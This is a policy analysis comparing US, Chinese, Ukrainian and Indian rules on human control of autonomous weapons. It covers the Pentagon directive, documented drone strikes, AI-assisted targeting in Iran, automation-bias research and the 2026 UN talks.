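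The quantities are small for the money involved. The Nagastra-1R order and the August contracts total 1,290 munitions. Ukraine planned to buy that many small attack drones every two and a half hours in 2025, and the Pentagon's first Drone Dominance order was for more than 22,000. The 840 munitions India bought in August have a much longer range than most of those drones, but India would use them up quickly in a war like Ukraine's.

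India is also behind in software. Joshi thinks it has made notable progress in AI over five years but still clearly lags the United States and China. India has no publicly known program on the scale of Maven. The evidence of heavy investment in autonomous weapons is therefore weaker for India than for the other three countries.

India has a stronger record of wartime use than China. It fired munitions that home in on radars into Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country, and more than a year later India's former top general could still only guess where one of them had landed.

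## What do the four countries' own rules require of people?

None of the four countries has published a rule that a person must approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The United States has the most detailed public policy, which allows such weapons if senior officials approve them first. India has announced principles for evaluating military AI. Ukraine relies mostly on officials' statements and its general law-of-war rules, and China has published almost nothing about how its military decides these questions.

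A promise of human control may not specify who checks a weapon before soldiers use it, whether officials can waive that control, or who could enforce it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order that dates from 2012, sets American policy. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words as the Red Cross. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

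The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon's surroundings. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The directive requires neither manual control nor a human in the loop.

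Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) quotes an unnamed defence official who cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement. The official may have been describing what units do, which could well be stricter, but commanders can change that without anyone rewriting the directive.

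The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the United States does not ban these weapons either. Just Security was not aware of any report that the American military had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, or of any Pentagon statement that it had not.

The scrutiny a weapon gets depends mainly on whether the Pentagon classifies it as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

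In the earlier example of the wooded road, a reconnaissance drone might have just filmed a convoy. If the officer sends a loitering munition after those trucks, the attack is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead authorises an attack on any military truck along the eight kilometres, the munition is an autonomous weapon. Terminal guidance on a small attack drone is semi-autonomous because the pilot has already picked the target.

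Just Security describes a harder case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. An operator selected those tanks, but software would have to work out which tanks in the area had belonged to the formation. It is unclear whether the directive would let the swarm hunt them one by one as a semi-autonomous weapon.

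The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more instructions. These limits resemble the restrictions that Guterres and Spoljaric proposed in 2023, but the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could choose a large area and a long search.

### Senior review and its exceptions

The Pentagon must approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

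The officials must verify seven points at each stage. They first check the design and the plans, including the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Later they need evidence that operators understand the weapon and can switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must also have completed a full review by then.

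A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or expected surroundings requires a new review. This rule suits weapons that change every few years, but recognition software may need retraining every few weeks, as Ukraine's experience shows. Many small updates could together produce a very different weapon, even if none seemed substantial enough to require a review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. This exemption covers the warship gun that fires at incoming missiles. Similar exemptions apply to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and to non-lethal devices, such as jammers, that act on equipment.

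No exemption covers autonomous weapons that select people as targets, so they would need approval from senior officials. Those officials could approve them, whereas Guterres and Spoljaric want to ban such weapons altogether.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or software that is not itself a weapon system. It therefore does not cover Maven, even though Maven can propose both a target and the aircraft to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively.

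The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask for the waiver. The directive sets no time limit and does not define urgency. Even with a waiver, the Pentagon must still design the weapon for human judgement and carry out a legal review. But the waiver would let it skip the main check on a new weapon during a war, when it has the most reason to hurry.

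Outsiders can read the directive but not the decisions made under it. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, has since required the department to notify Congress of waivers, though the public may never hear about them.

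The Pentagon enforces its own rules, and it has been short of staff to do so. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's strategy for responsible AI, but the office that oversees this strategy had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found 29 of the strategy's 64 tasks incomplete in April, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A council that should coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These gaps make mistakes harder to catch, though they don't show that anyone approved an unsafe weapon.

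### Was the directive revised in 2026?

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, nine days after the UN and Red Cross appeal. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

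The memorandum does not make clear which way the revision would go. Trump wanted the military to remove "unnecessary barriers" to AI, but also to use only systems that are reliable and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast. He sent Hegseth six questions, including how the new rules would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026)). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update under President Biden, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first when it deploys weapons.

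CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, by counting it as a weapon system. This seems sensible, at least where a person has only a few seconds to check the software's choice. Under the current directive, three senior officials may have to approve a change to a drone's target-selection software, but none has to approve a change to the program that recommends targets to a whole headquarters.

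### Proposals in the 2027 defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee's bill would address part of this gap by requiring the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change."

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a bill that would write the existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it with a new directive. The bill would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if something went wrong. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, which investigators would need after a mistaken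 strike.

These requirements still would not make a person approve each attack, because someone could be able to stop a weapon without having approved its attack. They could also be hard to meet where jamming has cut the radio link. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, the Arms Control Association reported.

The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS. It leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Most of the language came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

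Neither chamber's proposals appear to have become law by early December. The Senate committee had put its rules on human judgement in the same bill as its proposal for an autonomy command, but the Pentagon may start setting up the command without waiting for the bill, and so without the new rules. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners wrote in a memo of 30 November that Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not legislate.

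### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 human control became an issue in a contract dispute between the US military and Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using in Maven. Hegseth's January strategy memo called for a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

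Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement on 26 February that current AI models were too unreliable to run weapons without people and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. But he thought such weapons might one day be essential to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

Pentagon officials replied that a private company should not decide how the military may use what it buys. They said they had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that law and policy already set the limits.

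The Pentagon had a point, since voters cannot remove a company's chief executive and a commander has to know that a program will still be available during an operation. But its assurance about existing policy was weaker than it sounded, because Directive 3000.09 permits the weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude. The Pentagon can also change the directive without Anthropic's agreement, which it would need to change a contract.

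On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's actions against an American technology company unprecedented. If the Pentagon objected only to Anthropic's terms, it could have bought another company's model. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that same night.

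Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation and scheduled arguments for May. After these rulings, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not on Pentagon contracts.

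Trump's June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into a policy for all suppliers, which applies however either case ends. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little less explicit, and a company might argue that a contract clause limiting use is different from a switch that turns the software off. But few suppliers are likely to test that argument if they could lose their government business.

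### Article 36 reviews

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons before using them. Under Article 36, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances.

China and Ukraine have joined the protocol, so Article 36 binds both. The United States signed but never ratified it, and India never signed, so neither is bound. The Pentagon's own directives still require legal reviews of new weapons, and its public review procedure is the most detailed among the four countries.

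A drone that selects its own targets is harder for lawyers to review than a rifle. They can learn most of what they need about a rifle from its design, but the drone's legality depends on how it behaves in places where nobody has tested it. If engineers show that a drone recognises military trucks reliably in open country but often confuses them with civilian lorries in towns, the lawyers could approve it for open country only. A good review would then limit commanders as well as designers, but only if someone told the brigade about the condition and repeated the tests after each major software update.

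Article 36 may cover more than the American directive because it refers to any "means or method of warfare". A program like Maven could arguably fall under that phrase, although states disagree about how far it extends.

Article 36 also does not require a person to approve attacks, and a state can review a fully autonomous weapon and conclude that it is lawful. No international body checks the reviews, and states don't have to publish them or even confirm that they took place.

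### India's framework for trustworthy AI

In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior military officer, launched a framework and guidelines for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces. The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The guidelines are meant for the people who build and assess AI systems.

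They could be useful in practice. For example, an evaluator testing software that finds vehicles in drone video might check whether it still works in dust or snow, whether an enemy can fool it with paint, and whether the officer using it can see why it flagged a particular truck. An army that buys from many start-ups, as India's does, benefits from asking the same questions of each one.

But the framework covers software quality and does not specify who must authorise an attack. A reliable system could meet all five principles and still select its own targets. India has not published an equivalent of the American senior review, and nothing public suggests that an outside body can stop a weapon that fails the evaluation.

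The framework might not apply to the munition that General Chauhan thinks hit the Kirana Hills, because that weapon may contain no AI. The American directive avoids this problem by covering any weapon that selects its own targets, whatever technology it uses.

Lieutenant General Sahni said that a human stayed in the loop when the Indian army used its decision-support software during Operation Sindoor. This assurance did not create a rule for the munitions the army bought afterwards.

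### Ukraine's statements and guidance

Ukraine's most direct known restriction comes from a January 2023 interview with the Associated Press. Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of a Ukrainian drone organisation, said that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons, though he thought this could change. The order is not public, so it is impossible to tell exactly what it covered or whether it is still in force.

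Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the same news agency that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". He became defence minister in January 2026. He was predicting rather than stating a policy, but his remark makes a permanent Ukrainian ban seem unlikely.

Ukraine's written guidance on AI mostly doesn't cover weapons. A 2024 government white paper on regulating AI, the main public document on AI rules, left out the defence sector. This is understandable for a country at war, but it means the paper gives drone commanders no guidance.

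Ukraine has also endorsed a US-led 2023 political declaration that calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command. The declaration is not legally binding, and a chain of command can exist without a person approving every strike.

Ukraine's firmest rules are its general ones. A 2017 defence ministry instruction explains how the armed forces must apply the law of war, and Ukrainian courts can convict soldiers of war crimes. An officer who launched a drone that searches for targets into a crowded town could not escape responsibility by blaming the software. But the crime would be hard to prove if the drone had destroyed itself and kept no record of what it recognised.

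As a party to Additional Protocol I, Ukraine has to review new weapons, but it has not made public how it reviews drones with AI guidance. Small companies and even individual brigades keep changing these drones, so a thorough legal review of every version seems unlikely.

### The little that is public about China's rules

China has never published anything like Directive 3000.09. The PLA probably has internal rules on autonomous weapons, given how much it stresses Party control, but neither foreigners nor most Chinese citizens can read them.

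China's publicly available rules are mostly general. In 2021 a committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI, which include keeping AI under human control at all times. The norms apply to AI in general and don't define control for a missile or a swarm. New regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, but state media published only a summary. It emphasizes realistic combat conditions and doesn't specify whether testers must check that an operator can stop a weapon.

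Public statements by Chinese officials, such as Jiang Bin's warning about algorithms, sound stricter than American policy, but China has published no order instructing officers to follow them. It also does not publish its Article 36 reviews of new weapons or a detailed description of how it conducts them.

Foreign governments can cite Directive 3000.09 to American officials, but China has published no comparable text. China's secrecy doesn't prove that its rules are lax, and some could be stricter than the American ones. The Pentagon also keeps its reviews of particular weapons secret.

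| | United States | China | Ukraine | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each attack? | No | No public rule; officials promise human control | No public rule; an officer described a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2023 | No public rule |
| Who reviews a weapon before use? | Three senior officials, twice, with exemptions; lawyers | The military, by an unpublished process | No public procedure for autonomous weapons | Evaluators of AI systems; no public procedure for autonomous weapons |
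| Can officials waive the rule? | Yes, the senior review, for urgent need | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Is it public? | The directive is, decisions on weapons are not | Almost nothing | Statements and general law-of-war rules | The principles are |
| Who can enforce it? | The Pentagon; Congress receives notice of waivers | The Party and the military | Commanders, and courts for war crimes | The defence ministry and the military |
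| Does Article 36 bind it? | No, but it reviews weapons under its own policy | Yes | Yes | No |

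## How much do people still decide in combat?

In 2026, people still chose the target in most attacks, but a few drones appear to have picked their own targets with no operator connected. In the war with Iran, American officers approved targets much faster than before because software had found and ranked many of them.

Drones under full human control were far more common in Ukraine than partly autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. At the time, no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. Ukrainian investigators think they have since found one that automated nearly every step.

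### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, a Molniya, flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team concluded that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without a pilot, according to Kramer (2026) in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

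By their account, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Its computer compared the ground with stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course. Near the station, the software was supposed to search the camera feed for an object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank, and dive on it. The drone never reached a tank because it failed to get around a building beside the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

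Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is popular in robotics. Its data was not encrypted, so they could view the terrain pictures and read code that they said showed which kinds of objects the drone would attack.

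The attack was part of a longer series of tests. Ukraine says Russia began testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia in May. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported that Russian forces had started using an autonomous Molniya there in large numbers. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found the same Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider.

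### What the wreckage can prove

Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. New York Times reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. But Meduza pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article.

Some of the clues are also weak. The missing antenna suggests that nobody was flying the drone by radio, but a drone sent to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The Nvidia computer could have been used only to match landmarks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the code is better evidence because it would show that the drone was searching for a target. So far, only the Ukrainian investigators' description of the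 code is public.

Even if they are right, governments could disagree about whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. A person had chosen the petrol station, and if the station was the target and the tank only the aim point, the attack resembled a cruise missile strike and the Pentagon's directive might well classify the drone as semi-autonomous. The Red Cross definition seems to fit better if the software could pick any tank it recognised, including one the operator had never seen.

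People, however, not the software, chose to attack a civilian place. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. A pilot with the same orders might have killed the same three people, but could also have seen Bubynets running and turned away, a possibility the drone's designers had removed.

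Bondar said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. This broader claim is harder to establish because nobody can examine every drone that has killed a soldier at the front.

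### Ukraine's test in 2024

Ukraine may have killed soldiers this way two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays a New Scientist interview with the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 to find and attack targets by themselves. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

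A drone maker benefits if his products sound deadly, and there is apparently no recording of the attack. A pilot who flies over a battlefield afterwards can see bodies and a burnt truck but may not be able to tell which weapon hit them. But the story would be awkward for a Ukrainian company to invent because, according to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people by its drones. Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. The prohibition that Lieutenant Colonel Honchar described in 2023 seems to have survived in some form, though the 2024 test suggests that someone was willing to make an exception.

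This may not have been the first such attack. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Saker, another Ukrainian company, said its Scout drone had already carried out small-scale attacks on its own. The Scout's software looked for military equipment such as tanks. The Kargu-2 may also have chosen its own targets in Libya in 2020.

Ukraine has continued testing autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times in late July 2026 about trials in Russian-occupied Crimea of systems that select targets on their own. Nobody had reported any deaths from the attacks in those trials by late August.

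### "Already used" but not confirmed against people

In August, Larson quoted Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross as saying that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield", but also reported that experts knew of no confirmed use of them to target people directly. The two statements are compatible because they cover different weapons.

Gisel was speaking of every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, while the experts meant only weapons whose software looks for people.

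| Weapon | What the software looked for | Does it support Gisel's statement? | Is it a confirmed case of targeting people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic gun on a warship | Fast incoming objects | Yes | No |
| Harop over Pakistan, 2025 | Radars | Yes, if no operator was controlling it | No |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Probably propane tanks | Yes, if the Ukrainian findings are right | No, although three people died |
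| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Apparently soldiers and vehicles | Yes, if the maker's account is right | No, only a claim |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unclear | No |

The experts' statement is accurate but could be falsely reassuring, because a weapon can kill people without targeting them. The proposed ban on weapons that target people would probably not cover the Molniya if it was searching for propane tanks. The limits that Guterres and Spoljaric proposed in 2023 on where a force may use autonomous weapons would matter more in Zaporizhzhia, where almost any stray drone can hit civilians.

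The 2024 quadcopters would be the clearest breach of what Guterres and Spoljaric call a moral red line. Confirming that would require the drones' software or a recording from one of them, and little of either may survive an attack that destroys the drone.

### A thousand targets in a day

People were supposed to approve every strike in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, which proposes targets and ranks the weapons that could hit them. CSIS says that was ten times what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

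After three weeks, the pace had slowed to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor. The White House's total for the first 38 days was more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

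Commanders could ask the system for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Language models have made this work faster. According to CSIS, an unnamed official at the US agency that analyses satellite images estimated that they increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Targeting would then be fifty times as fast if the two gains multiply, though the official's estimate is not a measurement from the war.

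The Army has aimed for a much higher rate than the one in Iran. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in exercises, wanted to be able to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 50 people shared the work of reviewing those targets, each target would get three minutes of one person's time. With 20 people, the size of the corps' targeting cell in those exercises, it would get 72 seconds.

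| Pace | Targets an hour | Time for each with 50 reviewers | Time for each with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corps' aim | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Iran, first 24 hours | About 42 | 72 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Iran, average over 38 days | About 14 | 3.5 hours | 84 minutes |

The rows on Iran assume a constant number of reviewers day and night. The Pentagon has not published the real number, and the targets surely did not arrive evenly. Still, the first-day total does not show that officers had only seconds for each strike. A military that chooses when to start a war also normally prepares many targets beforehand, so some reviews may have taken place weeks earlier.

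Three minutes can be more than enough or far too short. The corps' aim includes decisions to dismiss a target, and many of those are easy. If reviewers rejected 700 obvious false alarms in 30 seconds each, they would have almost nine minutes for each of the other 300. But if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to examine every target, each would have one minute per target.

An analyst can compare a picture with its label in one minute, but checking whether families have moved into the building next door takes longer, and the picture may not show it.

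### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 170 people died, most of them children. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

The school building had once been part of a military base. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. He also writes that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, yet he calls AI's role unclear. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

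Both explanations could be partly right. If a person failed to update a map years ago, a program that uses it will repeat the mistake and may put the building high on a list, where it looks freshly checked. An officer who reviews the target against the same map will find nothing wrong, however long the review takes. To catch the error, someone would have had to check a recent satellite image or another source that did not depend on the old record.

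The Minab case is therefore weak evidence that software chose badly, but better evidence that human review can fail when the reviewer relies on the same data as the program. The assessment was preliminary, and a full inquiry would need to establish who last checked the building and what the reviewer saw on screen. The White House said that all the campaign's targets were legitimate military ones, which is hard to reconcile with Central Command's account of the school.

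### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, worried that human approval in the Iran campaign could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite reasons to doubt it. Researchers have tested this tendency in experiments, but rarely with officers choosing real targets.

The test closest to a strike decision is reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024). More than 500 people took part in two simulations. They saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to identify it as enemy or civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they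 reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

The result is striking because the robot's advice was random, but the participants had no way of finding that out. They were also not soldiers, and the task was hard enough that many of them were probably guessing, which gave them more reason to listen to a second opinion.

Training in AI did not fully protect doctors from its errors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included judging its answers critically. Half received correct advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.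 The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

The effect was smaller than in Holbrook's simulations, perhaps because the doctors knew their field well and had more time. But 20 hours of training did not prevent it, and the standard Maven course is planned to last eight hours. Diagnosis differs from targeting, but both require a trained person to check a confident recommendation against incomplete evidence.

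*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) had a much larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. An officer who has just taken a short course on AI may therefore be among those most likely to rely on it too much. Most participants had no military role, however, so the study is better evidence about people in general than about experienced targeting staff.

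None of these experiments show how often officers wrongly accepted a target in Iran. To measure that, the Pentagon could mix known mistakes into a training exercise, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. This would be cheap and would give better evidence of human control than a promise that a person always decides.

### The case for trusting the software

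People under stress also make deadly mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was diving toward them. Software that fired only at aircraft on an attacking course might not have shot it down.

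Fatigue and fear affect drone crews as well, since both armies in Ukraine hunt each other's pilots. Bondar's study for CSIS found that automatic target recognition relieves tired or less skilled operators of some of their workload and can identify some decoys and camouflaged targets that deceive the human eye. Kramer reports that some experts go further and say the law should one day require AI in weapons. A weapon with a camera could turn away if it detected a family that had just walked into the street, whereas an artillery shell would continue on its path.

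Fewer misses would also mean fewer stray explosions and, in towns, fewer drones crashing into houses. By the Ukrainian estimates, guidance raises a new pilot's hit rate from 15% to 75%, which cuts misses from almost six per hit to one for every three hits.

These are good arguments for better guidance, but most of them don't require taking the choice of target away from people. In the drones behind the Ukrainian figures, a pilot usually marks the target and software steers the last stretch. Nobody has published comparable figures for drones that find their own targets. The result Kokhanovskyy described, if true, is not very impressive. Ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, while ten drones with pilots and good guidance would be expected to hit seven or eight targets, if there were that many to find. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the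 loop was militarily more effective.

The comparison with a frightened soldier is also a little unfair. A rifleman at a checkpoint may have a second to decide whether an approaching car is dangerous, but a drone pilot watches video from a distance and can often circle for another look. Software that replaces the pilot therefore has to meet a higher standard. Accuracy against tanks would not be enough, because the hardest judgements concern people, and the recognition programs in Ukraine could not yet make those reliably.

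A more convincing way to spare civilians with software would be to check each proposed strike against recent images, school registers and lists of hospitals, and block the attack until a person has resolved any discrepancy. With good data, such a program might have stopped the strike in Minab. The person would still choose whether to attack, and a false alarm would usually only cause a delay.

### When there is no time to ask

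Defence against a mass attack is the strongest case for letting a weapon fire without approval. Suppose 20 jet-powered drones approach a power station at 500 kilometres per hour and the defenders detect them ten kilometres away, 72 seconds before they arrive. If one officer has to approve an interceptor for each drone, the officer has 3.6 seconds per decision, and less once the interceptors' flight time is counted. Adding officers helps, but an attacker can add drones more cheaply.

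Human approval at that speed would be close to meaningless, and insisting on it could get people in the power station killed. The targets carry no crew, and the defences operate in a limited area for a limited time. The Red Cross does not seek to ban all such defences, and the Pentagon exempts supervised ones from its senior review. Ukraine had the same reason to automate its interceptors.

But the argument applies only to defence against objects that are about to hit something. A drone searching for trucks 20 kilometres behind the front rarely has to strike that quickly, and its operators could often wait for a better picture. Jamming may prevent them from approving the attack, but the problem then is the connection rather than time. They could use a fibre-optic drone, mark the target before the link fails, or call off the mission.

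Even a purely defensive system can kill the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen. Their approval added little protection because they had almost no time and little other information. The decisions that could have saved the Tornado came earlier, when people set the rules for classifying missiles and decided how the battery would recognise friendly aircraft.

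## What did the four countries want from the UN talks, and what was agreed?

Before the November 2026 conference, the United States wanted non-binding guidance, India wanted more discussion, and China had proposed a ban so narrow that it would cover few weapons. Ukraine, which had been cautious, was reported to be open to a new protocol. On 21 November, all four and the other parties to the CCW agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

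A protocol is a treaty attached to the convention, and it binds only the states that join it. All four countries have joined the 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers, so none of them rejects binding weapons rules on principle. But no army depended on blinding lasers, so they were much easier to give up than autonomous weapons are.

### The United States: existing law is enough

The United States holds that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. In a working paper of 4 November, described by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), it argued for a non-binding document that states could revise as technology and military practice changed, and could start following without waiting for ratification. It also said in the paper that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

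The Biden administration had also opposed a treaty. In 2023 the State Department said it was not the right time to begin negotiations because states still disagreed on basic issues. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the United States also feared a treaty would hold back the countries that obeyed it.

That fear has some basis, because inspectors could not easily verify a limit that depends on a software setting. The argument about speed is weaker. The American paper proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031, but seven countries that wanted a treaty thought they could draft one in a year.

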